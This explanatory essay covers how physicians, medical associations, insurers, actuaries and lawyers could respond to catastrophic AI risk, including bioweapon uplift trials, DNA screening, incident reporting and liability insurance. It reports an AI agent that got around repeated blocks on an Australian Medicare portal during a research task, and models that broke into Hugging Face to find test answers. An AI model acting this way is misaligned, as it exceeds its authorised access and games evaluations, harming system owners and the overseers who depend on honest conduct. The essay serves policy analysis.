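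Presidents Biden and Xi accepted some of this in November 2024, when they agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. IPPNW has good reason to want more. Even if a human officer made the final decision, AI software might interpret the satellite data, and the officer would have a few minutes to question its report of an attack. But software might also make a false alarm less likely if it were better at recognising sunlight on clouds, which seems to have caused the 1983 alarm. Engineers and military officers would have to settle that question. IPPNW is worth hearing on it because it has worked on nuclear weapons for over forty years, though its members' medical training adds little.

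The group also demands that nobody use nuclear reactors to power AI. In the 1980s, the group kept nuclear power off its agenda to avoid dividing its members. A doctor who wants AI kept out of missile warning may well favour reactors, so the second demand could reduce support for the first.

### Physicians for AI Safety

Armitage and two other doctors, Esha Khurana and Erik Jentzen, launched Physicians for AI Safety in September 2026. Khurana is a psychiatrist at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, and Jentzen is a German physician who works in Basel. Doctors and medical students in any country can sign the group's one-sentence statement, which calls for "preventing severe harm from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

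The sentence closely follows the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement but replaces "the risk of extinction" with "severe harm". More doctors will be able to sign it, including those who think extinction is far-fetched. But a long list of names will show less about what the signatories believe, because one may be thinking of an engineered pandemic and another of a teenager who has stopped talking to anyone but a chatbot.

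The founders, Armitage, Khurana and Jentzen (2026), take a more specific position in *Physicians for AI Safety*. They support safety research, independent third-party testing, safeguards against misuse, openness about abilities and incidents, and "urgent, effective" national and international governance. They oppose deploying advanced systems that "lack proven safeguards against harm", though they do not oppose all AI. Taken literally, this would prevent a great deal of deployment, because computer scientists cannot yet prove that such safeguards work. Signatories endorse only the sentence, so they don't have to agree with any of these positions.

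Neither the founders' article nor the letter Armitage sent to prospective signatories, which Deaton reprinted, gives the number of people who have signed. The letter names one signatory, the anti-nuclear campaigner Ira Helfand. Until the group publishes a count, it is unclear whether it represents dozens of doctors or thousands.

### The Medicare portal

The founders built their case around an incident in Australia. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending ran into repeated blocks on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government website. It found ways around them, retrieved public and non-public information, and wrote files to the internal server. OpenAI discovered this in August, during an internal review of misbehaviour by its models. It told Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September, in an email to a public inbox. The Australian prime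 minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed the break-in two weeks later.

Three other systems may have been affected, including those of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and Victoria's health department. The government does not believe the agent reached any personal information.

This is more worrying in one respect than the break-ins disclosed in July. Testers had told those models to hack something, whereas the agent in Australia had been given an ordinary research task, the kind a journalist might set. Armitage, Khurana and Jentzen call this the first publicly reported case of an AI agent breaching a government system without being told to.

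They also argue that the same behaviour in a prescribing system or a patient monitor would put patients at direct risk. It would, but the incident involved a statistics website, and it doesn't show that an agent could get into a clinical system or would have any reason to. Doctors could help by working out which intrusions would hurt people. Hospital staff notice within minutes when the computers go down, and switch to paper. But if an agent altered some of the doses in a prescribing system, perhaps by accident while trying to finish another task, staff might follow the wrong doses for days.

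### What the associations have said

Deaton attributes the new group's sentence to the group itself but also, mistakenly, to "six prominent physician organizations." Those six had issued a different statement that same week about a different problem.

At a summit in Washington on 29 September 2026, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that AI could give a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". He also said that Sam Altman had told him it would now be malpractice to diagnose or prescribe without at least checking AI. An OpenAI sales executive made much the same claim at the summit. Earlier that month, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the investor Vinod Khosla had argued in *JAMA* that AI alone would probably do better than a doctor at the thinking parts of medicine, whether or not the doctor used AI.

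The American Medical Association and five specialty societies answered the next day, according to *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* (Littrell, 2026). However, the American College of Physicians' *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (2026) is dated 1 October. The groups objected that such claims "diminish physician expertise and risk undermining patients' trust", and said that doctors, unlike AI, take responsibility for the care they give. Their statement defended doctors' place in the clinic and did not warn of severe or catastrophic harm from AI.

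The American Medical Association's other work on AI is also about health care. It prefers the term "augmented intelligence", to stress that the technology should assist people and not replace them, and it told a Senate committee that physicians' expertise "cannot be substituted". At its annual meeting in June 2026, it adopted policies on how insurers use AI and opposed autonomous systems as substitutes for physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *From Medicaid work requirement exemptions to AI safeguards in coverage*. Henry (2026) reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that the delegates also wanted evidence-based care built into medical AI and more openness about how it works. The association's *AMA advances framework for clinical AI liability* deals with who should answer for mistakes. A resolution it received in March 2026 would have had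 it draft model laws to stop AI "providers" from getting medical licences (American Medical Association, 2026).

The World Medical Association, a federation of national associations, limits its *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) to "all uses of AI in medicine". The statement requires a licensed physician to keep final authority over AI outputs that affect a patient. It includes a paragraph on AI's environmental impact but doesn't mention engineered pathogens or AI systems that escape control outside a hospital. The association has taken a wider view before, when it joined the campaign for the nuclear ban treaty.

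Two provisions of the World Medical Association's statement would still help in a disaster. The association wants doctors to keep up the skills they would need if AI systems failed, with documented procedures and regular practice. A hospital that followed this advice would cope better with a cyberattack, whether a person or an AI was behind it. The statement also says that doctors must be able to report incidents that result from the use of AI in health care, but it doesn't specify who should receive the reports.

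### Why they hold back

Associations answer first to their members, who have more immediate worries about AI than extinction. In an American Medical Association survey of nearly 1,700 physicians, 81% used AI at work, more than twice the share in 2023. Respondents named clear rules on liability among their top priorities for regulation. Richard Anderson, who runs a large malpractice insurer, explained on a podcast quoted by Littrell that if a doctor follows an AI recommendation that departs from the usual standard of care and the patient does badly, the doctor has by definition violated that standard. If executives and ministers also say it is malpractice *not* to consult AI, doctors can reasonably feel they will be blamed either way.

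This also makes it awkward for the associations to warn of a catastrophe. They are publicly arguing with AI companies over who should treat patients, so a call to slow down AI would look like part of that argument. Other writers in the medical press would oppose it on patients' behalf. In *Why a slowdown on AI could cost patients their lives*, Newton (2026) asks why anyone should wait because of speculation when AI is already helping doctors.

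Lack of expertise is a good reason for medical associations to keep quiet about loss of control, but not about an engineered outbreak, which their members would have to respond to from the first day. They may just not have taken up the subject yet. The American Medical Association took almost twenty years after the Boston articles to accept the argument about nuclear war.

Members could speed this up. The British Medical Association began its inquiry into nuclear war because its members had passed a resolution, and delegates to the American Medical Association already bring it resolutions on AI. Delegates could request a study of how hospitals would handle an engineered pandemic without taking a view on superintelligence or criticizing the AI software that writes doctors' notes.

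### Testing whether AI helps a novice

Biologists have run uplift studies, which are trials that measure how much AI would help someone make a biological weapon. This is more useful than signing statements. The three studies below used quite different tasks.

| Trial | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | 50 biologists with doctorates, 50 students | Written answers about the steps in making a biological threat | GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students; neither gain was statistically significant |
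| Anthropic, May 2025 | Groups of 8 to 10 people | Up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon | Average score of 63% with Claude Opus 4, 25% with the internet alone |
| Active Site, February 2026 | 153 novices | Eight weeks of laboratory work, with safe materials, on the steps used to build a virus from its genetic sequence | 4 of 77 people completed the main steps with AI, 5 of 76 with the internet alone |

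Between the first trial and the second, AI models went from giving little help on paper to giving a lot. A computer-based study by Scale AI and SecureBio, also from early 2026, similarly found that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate on biology questions relevant to weapons as novices without them.

The advantage almost disappeared in the laboratory. Active Site's volunteers had to handle cells and liquids by hand, and hardly any of them finished. This supports the biologists who have long said that much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and can't easily get it from instructions.

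The result doesn't rule out that AI helps, because so few people finished in either group. If AI had doubled the completion rate, from about 7% to 13%, a trial of this size would have missed the effect roughly three times out of four. The volunteers with AI did better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 69% of them succeeded, against 55% of the others, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (meaning AI made success less likely) to 2.62.

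The trial also used models from mid-2025, which the companies had replaced by the time the results came out and have replaced again since. A trial in which people do laboratory work can't go much faster, because cells still take just as long to grow. Researchers could shorten the delay by keeping a laboratory and volunteers ready to start whenever a much better model appears.

Even a fast and much larger trial would miss some things. The test was too easy in that the volunteers had a working laboratory and supplies, which a terrorist would need to acquire without attracting attention. But the volunteers had only eight weeks and no strong reason to persist, whereas a determined group might try for years. And because they were novices, the trial did not measure how much AI would help a trained virologist, who may be the more dangerous user. Microbiologists would have to judge how much each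 of these limitations matters, and AI developers pay some of those best placed to do it.

### Screening DNA orders

Anyone who wants to build a virus from its sequence needs the DNA, and most laboratories buy theirs from companies that make it to order. These companies therefore have a chance to stop someone from building a weapon, however that person got the instructions. In 2002 American researchers showed that the danger was real by assembling live poliovirus from DNA they had bought by mail.

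A company that screens its orders runs two checks. Software compares the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and a biologist reviews any order with a close match. The company also checks that the customer is a real person at a real institution with a plausible reason to want the sequence. A vaccine laboratory may legitimately order part of a dangerous virus, so checking the customer matters as much as checking the sequence.

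Both checks can fail. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's knowledge, ordered lightly disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 sent the DNA. Some may not have been screening at all, while others had software that missed the disguised fragments.

AI adds a newer problem, because protein design software can rewrite a toxin so that its sequence looks unfamiliar while its shape, and perhaps its effect, stays the same. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere used such software to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 dangerous proteins, then ran them through the screening programs that companies use, and many got through. After their makers updated them, the programs caught on average 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work. The researchers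 made none of the proteins, so they could only predict which ones would be harmful. They told the makers about the weakness before making it public, as security researchers do with software flaws, and this seems a good model for biologists who find similar flaws in screening.

Screening would still miss a dangerous sequence that resembled nothing in the database. It can't stop someone who grows a pathogen from a natural sample or prints DNA on a benchtop machine that doesn't screen. It also depends on every company taking part, because a customer refused by one can try another. In 2024 the White House told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement for those rules. Conditions on grants don't bind anyone who pays with their own money. A law requiring every seller to screen would cover those purchases too, at least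 within one country. Microbiologists and medical associations could support such a law without predicting anything about AI.

### Preparing for the outbreak

If testing and screening both fail, doctors are likely to be the first to see the result. In June 1981, doctors in Los Angeles published the first description of AIDS after noticing a rare form of pneumonia in five young men during ordinary clinical work. But doctors can spot an unusual illness only after people become ill. People with HIV can feel well for a decade, so the report came years after the virus had begun to spread.

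Testing sewage could provide an earlier warning. Laboratories already test it for known viruses such as polio. A more general method is to sequence all the genetic material in samples taken every few days and look for any sequence whose share keeps growing. Its main advantage against a newly designed pathogen is that nobody has to know in advance what to look for. The method works only where people collect samples, and only once enough of the population is shedding the pathogen for it to show up among all the harmless material.

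Early warning is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If infections double every three days, a warning that comes nine days sooner reaches the authorities when there are one-eighth as many cases. They might then be able to trace every patient's contacts instead of closing a city.

The warning has to be followed by measures that work. The first Covid-19 vaccine was authorised 326 days after the virus's genome was published, and CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines, wants to cut this to 100. Even then, people would have to rely on masks, clean air and distancing for more than three months. Doctors and hospital managers can work out how many reusable respirators a region would need to keep its nurses, power workers and food suppliers at work. This kind of planning is the part of the Boston method that most obviously fits AI.

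None of these preparations would reveal whether someone had made the pathogen or used AI to do so, but that makes no difference to the patients. The same preparations help against natural outbreaks, so the money would not be wasted if fears about AI proved wrong.

### Reporting AI incidents like side effects

After thalidomide, medicine developed a way to learn about dangers that testing had missed. Doctors prescribed the drug for morning sickness in the late 1950s, and about 10,000 children were born with malformed limbs or other injuries. In December 1961 an Australian obstetrician, William McBride, asked in a short letter to *The Lancet* whether other doctors had seen the same thing. Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964 so that doctors could report such suspicions, and the WHO began pooling reports from several countries in 1968.

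The doctor who files a report doesn't have to prove that the drug was responsible. Analysts collect the reports and look for combinations that come up too often. One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

PRR = (share of reports on this drug that mention the reaction) ÷ (share of reports on all other drugs that mention it)

Suppose a regulator has 1,000 reports about a new drug, and 20 of them (2%) mention liver failure. If liver failure appears in 0.5% of the reports on other drugs, the first share is four times the second. British regulators have used a ratio of at least 2, with three or more cases and a statistical test, only as a reason to look more closely, because the reports don't show how many people took the drug without harm.

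A similar system for AI would collect reports of agents that bypassed access controls, deceived their users or carried on after someone told them to stop. Each incident might look like a fluke to the company involved, as the first thalidomide cases did to individual doctors, but analysts with all the reports could see whether one model appeared in them more often than others.

The weaknesses would carry over too. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies and found that 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported in the typical study. Reporting systems are also poor at detecting an increase in a common condition. Doctors who saw heart attacks in older patients on the painkiller Vioxx had little reason to suspect the drug, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 only after a randomised trial revealed the danger.

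Victims of AI incidents also often don't know that anything has happened. A patient with a rash goes to the doctor, but the Australian government learned of the break-in from OpenAI, twelve weeks after it happened. Voluntary reports from users would have missed it. Reports would have to come mainly from developers, and drug regulation again offers a model. American drug companies have 15 days to report a reaction that is both serious and unexpected. A California law passed in 2025 gives frontier developers the same 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but the definition mainly covers deaths, injuries and heightened catastrophic risk, so an agent's intrusion into a statistics portal would probably not qualify. That threshold is too high for a system meant to catch warnings. Developers should also have a better place to send reports than a public inbox.

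Regulators would also need to be able to search a company's records, since a developer that doesn't look for failures will have none to report. Even then, reporting would not help if the first serious loss of control left people unable to respond, though the incidents of 2026 suggest that smaller failures are likely to come first.

Hospitals could contribute incident reports. If a pharmacist noticed today that a prescribing system had changed a dose, they would probably report a software fault, and the technicians would restore the correct dose without investigating further. The technicians could instead save the logs and alert other hospitals with the same system. The pharmacist couldn't tell whether a bug, a human intruder or an AI agent had changed the dose, but someone who compared reports from twenty hospitals might be able to.

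## What can lawyers, insurers and actuaries do about catastrophic AI risk?

An incident report does little good if the company involved has no reason to change. Liability law is supposed to provide one by making companies pay for the harm they cause. Ideally, a company would then keep spending on safety until an extra dollar prevented less than a dollar of expected harm. Lawyers, insurers and actuaries run much of this system, so they can influence AI companies' costs in a way that doctors never could with nuclear weapons.

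### When the loss is bigger than the company

Suppose an AI developer's work has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe that does $10 trillion of damage. The expected loss is 0.001 × $10 trillion, or $10 billion a year. If the developer can pay at most $500 billion before it goes bankrupt, its own expected loss is 0.001 × $500 billion, or $0.5 billion a year. Victims and taxpayers bear the other $9.5 billion.

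Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion a year and would halve the risk. It would save the world $5 billion a year but the company only $0.25 billion, so a company that cared only about money wouldn't pay for it. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof", because past a certain point a court can't take anything more from it. The $500 billion also overstates what a court could collect, since much of a technology company's wealth is in its shares, which would collapse in price after a catastrophe, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction.

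Victims of a smaller disaster would still usually have to prove negligence, meaning that the developer failed to take reasonable care. That is difficult when experts in the field don't agree on what reasonable care would be. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) therefore recommends strict liability for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The developer would then pay whether or not it had been careless.

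Trout later came to doubt that inability to pay was the main problem. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) considers a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company, and finds that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay it. Trout also guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would behave much the same if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. Competition for customers, founders' overconfidence and rivals' ability to copy safety research for free seem to matter more. This argument is persuasive for a $20 billion accident, but none of these companies could pay for a $10 trillion one.

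### Damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes making developers pay before a catastrophe happens. According to a commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, if an AI system caused modest harm in a way that could easily have become a disaster, the court would add punitive damages for the disaster that didn't happen.

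In the example above, these damages would have to make up the missing $9.5 billion a year on average. If near misses happened once every ten years, each would have to cost the developer $95 billion, which it could pay, but if they happened once a century, the figure would be $950 billion, almost twice what the company has. The method therefore works only for dangers that give fairly frequent warnings. Weil accepts this limit in a blog post for LawAI and adds that liability can't sensibly make one developer pay for the race it sets off among its rivals.

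The 2026 break-ins suggest how hard such a case would be. The OpenAI models that got into Hugging Face were looking for the answers to their test, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI, has asked it for a full log of the models' actions and $100 million worth of computing for community defences, and OpenAI has not agreed. To award damages on Weil's theory, a jury would have to decide how close models that were cheating on a test had come to causing a catastrophe, and expert witnesses would disagree widely about that.

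American constitutional law is another obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be acceptable. The Court has also let juries consider harm that was likely but didn't happen, which supports Weil's proposal, but $95 billion in punitive damages on top of a few million in compensation would far exceed a ratio of ten to one.

Developers might also learn to prevent the small harms that serve as warnings without making a disaster less likely. For example, a company could train its agents to stay away from government websites but leave them just as reckless in general. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil concedes the problem and replies that damages should depend on how much preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk. This is the right principle, but it requires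 the jury to estimate another quantity that nobody knows how to measure.

### What insurers do besides paying claims

Weil's package also includes compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous abilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. Insurance can make a company less careful because someone else will pay for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. But the insurer has its own money at stake and can set terms that encourage care. It can charge reckless customers more, make them pay the first part of any loss, inspect their premises or require particular precautions. It can also refuse to pay if they break the terms, or refuse to insure them at all.

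Insurers have sometimes been very good at reducing the risks they cover. Fire underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and American states and cities now adopt its model codes as law. Car insurers set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, and manufacturers design cars with its crash tests in mind. Refusing cover can also be powerful, as in 2012, when the United States and its allies cut Iran's oil exports by denying tankers the liability insurance they needed to dock at most major terminals.

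Insurance against hacking is a less encouraging precedent. According to CSIS, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that these insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked customers shallow questions about security, and arguably financed criminals by reimbursing ransoms. Trout notes that at least some insurers made customers add a second login step. CSIS accepts the criticism and says insurers fell short because they couldn't see inside their customers' systems. It wants governments to license independent bodies to check AI systems, an idea developed by Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored the CSIS paper.

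### Exclusions and new policies

Most insurers have responded to AI by trying to exclude it from their policies. Standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability cover took effect in the United States in January 2026. More than 60 insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions, and state regulators have approved over 80% of the requests. One insurer, W. R. Berkley, wants to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company might lose its cover just because a plaintiff mentions AI in a lawsuit. Others want exclusions available but may not use them. AIG, for example, obtained permission for an exclusion but said it had no plans to use it.

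The company that drafts standard insurance policy wording confirmed in July 2026 that it was working on exclusions for AI agents. In November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were still spreading and that most brokers' clients hadn't checked their policies. Older policies may cover AI by accident. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 industry report, describes insurers' exposure to AI agents as largely unpriced. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes) reports that more than 90% of that exposure may be in policies that weren't designed for agents.

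A few insurers sell cover for AI. Munich Re pays if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level, and Armilla covers errors and invented facts up to $25 million. In June 2026 the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) insures agents for up to $50 million if they meet its own safety standard and pass a third-party evaluation every quarter.

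Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC's founders included an early Anthropic employee and a former chief operating officer of METR, so they know the technology well. But Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* argues that evaluation data isn't independent when the evaluator is also the insurer. An insurer that expects to pay for failures has a good reason to test strictly, but a new company that needs customers also has a reason to let them pass.

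These policies and most of the exclusions apply to businesses that use AI. A bank that can't insure an AI agent may decide not to give it control of payments, which would be a useful restraint on deployment. But a developer can still train its next model without insurance, because no law requires developers to be insured. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Anthropic warned investors in October that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

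Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove "exaggerated or unwarranted". They noted that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialist market to grow as one did for hacking. They may well be right about ordinary mistakes, but the gap in coverage would be much larger for catastrophes. A $50 million policy would cover one part in 200,000 of a $10 trillion loss.

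### The nuclear bargain

In the 1950s, American utilities would not build nuclear power stations without affordable insurance, and insurers would not take on the cost of a major accident. Congress resolved this with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. It directed all claims to the plant's operator, made insurance compulsory and capped the total victims could recover. Insurers pooled their money to provide up to $60 million, and the government promised another $500 million.

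Since 1975 the operators have gradually taken over the government's share. Each site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Congress would have to decide how to handle any costs above that. Each utility would help pay for the others' accidents, so it has a reason to care how they run their plants.

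The insurers' pool sends engineers to inspect and rate each nuclear plant, and the rating affects the plant's premium. Trout reports that these ratings correlate with the regulator's findings. The industry also polices itself through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which it founded after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. One mutual insurer requires its members to join the institute. According to Trout, the institute once forced out a utility's two top executives by telling the utility's board and the regulator that the executives had ignored warnings.

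Insurers also seem to have judged the danger better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected one serious accident in about 400 reactor-years, while an official 1975 study had estimated one in 20,000. A 1992 review found that the insurers had been closer. They deserve some credit, but perhaps less than this suggests, because the 1981 study came after Three Mile Island, so the premiums may already have reflected the accident. Insurers also routinely charge extra when they are unsure.

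A similar comparison would be useful for AI, even with an imprecise premium. When a developer reports that its models pose little risk, an outside insurer's price would show whether someone with money at stake agreed.

Critics of Price-Anderson regard the cap as a subsidy, because operators don't pay for the worst accidents they might cause. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at 21.5 trillion yen, which was then nearly $200 billion and is more than ten times the present American cap. Estimates of the subsidy's value vary widely. In 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at $22 million per reactor per year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes later corrected their method and got about $2.3 million, and in 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated $600,000. Each figure depends on a guess about how likely a very large accident is.

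Supporters can reply that victims are better off with a guaranteed fund, because a bankrupt utility couldn't pay $200 billion anyway. That is a good argument for compulsory insurance, but it doesn't show that the act made reactors safer. The insurers' inspections probably helped, but their effect is hard to separate from that of government inspections at the same plants and the industry's alarm after Three Mile Island. No American accident has been large enough to test the fund. After Three Mile Island, the insurers paid only about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

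### Compulsory insurance for AI developers

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) treats nuclear energy as the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory insurance like the nuclear industry's. Under Trout's proposal, the most detailed version, only the few developers of the most advanced models would have to buy it. They would need at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, such as attacks with biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure, and they couldn't use a captive, which is an insurer owned by the company it insures.

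Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. The market would probably fail above $500 million. Trout therefore wants AI developers to form a mutual insurer, which they would own together, under the threat that the government will otherwise make commercial insurers form a pool.

Cover of $2 billion would cost a developer $200 million a year at a 10% premium. That is a fiftieth of the $10 billion expected loss in the earlier example, so the premium alone wouldn't make the developer nearly careful enough. The scheme would have to work mainly through inspection, shared safety research and the threat of refusing cover. A mutual could borrow engineers from its members for their expertise, but members in a hurry might press it to be lenient. Trout works for AIUC, which could gain from such a market but did not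 fund the research.

Reactors are also easier to insure than AI models. CSIS points out that the United States has about a hundred reactors, in known places and under one federal regulator, while thousands of unrelated businesses use the same few AI models. This difference matters less for a catastrophe that begins inside a developer's own laboratory. For misuse, the hard part may be proving whose model was responsible, since a terrorist might have used several models and other sources. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) also predicts disputes over what counts as an insurable "AI incident".

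The government would still have to deal with the largest losses. In one industry proposal that CSIS describes, private insurers would cover about $500 million, an industry fund would cover tens of billions, and the government would cover losses above that. CSIS wants Congress to prepare such a scheme but wait for better data on losses before setting its terms. If the government contributed without requiring inspections, it would only shift more of the risk from developers to taxpayers.

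### Pricing something that has never happened

An actuary normally estimates how often a loss occurs and how large it is on average, then multiplies the two. The insurer sells many policies so that good and bad luck mostly cancel out. If σ is the standard deviation of the loss on one policy (a measure of how much it varies), n is the number of policies and ρ is the correlation between any two, then:

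Standard deviation of the average loss = σ × √((1 − ρ)/n + ρ)

If an insurer sells 10,000 independent policies, the standard deviation of its average loss per policy is 1% of that for a single policy, so it can predict its costs quite precisely. If the losses on any two policies have a correlation of only 0.1, the figure never falls below about 32%, however many policies the insurer sells. Policies on businesses that all use the same AI model could easily be correlated, because one flaw might hurt them all on the same day.

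For rare disasters, actuaries often fit a curve to the large losses on record and extend it to larger ones. One common choice, the Pareto distribution, has a parameter α that determines how quickly bigger losses become rarer. Suppose that AI causes a loss of more than $1 billion about once in ten years. Then:

Yearly chance of a loss above x = 0.1 × ($1 billion ÷ x)^α

| α | Estimated frequency of a loss above $10 trillion |
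|---|---|
| 0.5 | Once in 1,000 years |
| 1 | Once in 100,000 years |
| 1.5 | Once in 10 million years |

An actuary can estimate α for hurricanes from a long record of storms. The AI losses CSIS lists range from the 812 Canadian dollars a chatbot's mistake cost Air Canada to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. These losses involve different kinds of harm, and an actuary could learn nothing about an engineered pandemic by fitting a curve to them.

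Actuaries also can't learn much from the absence of a catastrophe so far. If the yearly risk is constant and n years pass without a catastrophe, they can say with 95% confidence only that the risk is below roughly 3/n. Ruling out a yearly risk of 0.1% would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe, and the risk from AI is not constant.

Another method is to break the disaster into steps and estimate the probability of each. The official reactor study of 1975 did this by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, but its risk estimates still seem to have been far too low. For an AI-assisted pandemic, an actuary could estimate one step from uplift studies and another from tests of DNA screening. The number of people who would try to cause one is much harder to estimate. For loss of control, there is data on hardly any of the steps.

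Insurers have at least thought of the danger from AI, and their record on catastrophes suggests that this matters a great deal. Trout finds that life insurers, who had modelled pandemics for years, coped fairly well with Covid-19. Business-interruption insurers took heavy losses because they hadn't foreseen long lockdowns. Before September 2001, American insurers commonly included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, and the attacks then cost the industry $32.5 billion.

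Insurers' rules don't require them to prepare for the very worst events. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. An insurer could meet that standard and still be ruined by an event with a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening in any year.

### What actuarial bodies have published

Actuarial bodies have written about AI mostly as a tool or a source of ordinary insurance claims. The International Actuarial Association's AI task force has worked on how actuaries should govern their own use of AI. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The new liability surface of AI agents* looks at OpenClaw, a program that can read a user's email and run commands on a computer, and at a forum where more than 770,000 AI agents registered within days. The case matters to catastrophic risk mainly because it shows how quickly many people can adopt the same agent.

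Actuaries have been much bolder about the climate. In 2023 Britain's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries and the University of Exeter published *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios*, which criticised financial firms' climate models. Some of these models predicted only mild economic damage from extreme warming because they left out tipping points and other severe effects. In *Planetary Solvency* (2025), the two bodies warned that the world could lose half its economic output between 2070 and 2090. That figure relies heavily on expert judgement, and the actuaries' reputation may make it sound more exact than it is.

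An actuary assessing an insurer asks what would ruin it, works back to how that could happen, and allows a larger margin where data are missing. Actuaries could review an AI developer's risk report in the same way, looking for scenarios it omits and for places where it treats a lack of evidence as evidence of safety. They would need computer scientists to judge the technical claims, but people who work on AI all day may not notice that a risk model leaves out the worst cases.

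### Lawyers on the inside

Lawyers have more access to AI companies than doctors or actuaries do, because companies can't raise money, sign contracts or defend lawsuits without them. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* pointed out that when Anthropic and OpenAI prepared to sell shares, their law firms had to decide how to describe the risk of extinction to investors.

Lawyers also advise the companies' directors. Both companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors can be personally liable if they make no good-faith effort to monitor the dangers central to the business. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak, because the board apparently had no system for overseeing food safety. A lawyer could warn an AI developer's board that it needs regular reports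 on dangerous behaviour by its models. But the duty is mainly to the company and its shareholders, and a board can satisfy it with a monitoring system that works badly.

If the board ignores the advice, the lawyer's options are limited. The American Bar Association's model rules let lawyers break a client's confidence to prevent "reasonably certain" death or serious injury, but even a 10% chance of human extinction doesn't meet that standard. California's rule is narrower because it requires a criminal act, and building a dangerous model may be legal.

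Employees have somewhat more freedom, partly because lawyers have worked to protect them. In 2024 the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig represented, for free, current and former OpenAI employees who wanted the right to warn the public about dangers. OpenAI had made some departing staff promise not to criticise the company or risk losing their shares. It dropped the practice after press reports.

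California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects employees who report a catastrophic danger, but only if their job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks. A programmer on another team who reported such a danger might have to rely on general whistleblower laws, which mostly protect people who report illegal acts. Lawyers could draft a broader rule and offer employees free, confidential advice before they decide whether to report a danger.

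### Drafting laws and bringing cases

The wording of a statute can determine who bears the risk. Ohio's House Bill 628, which was still in committee in August 2026, would license bodies to check AI systems. A developer that passed would be presumed not liable for harms in the category the body had checked. Victims could overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of serious wrongdoing, such as intentional misconduct or concealing a danger. This might encourage developers to seek outside checks, but it would also weaken the liability that Weil wants to strengthen.

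Vague wording in an insurance policy can delay compensation for years. After a cyberattack in 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers disputed whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a claim of about $1.4 billion. They settled in January 2024, a day before New Jersey's Supreme Court was due to hear the case. A compensation scheme for AI catastrophes would need much clearer rules on when it pays out.

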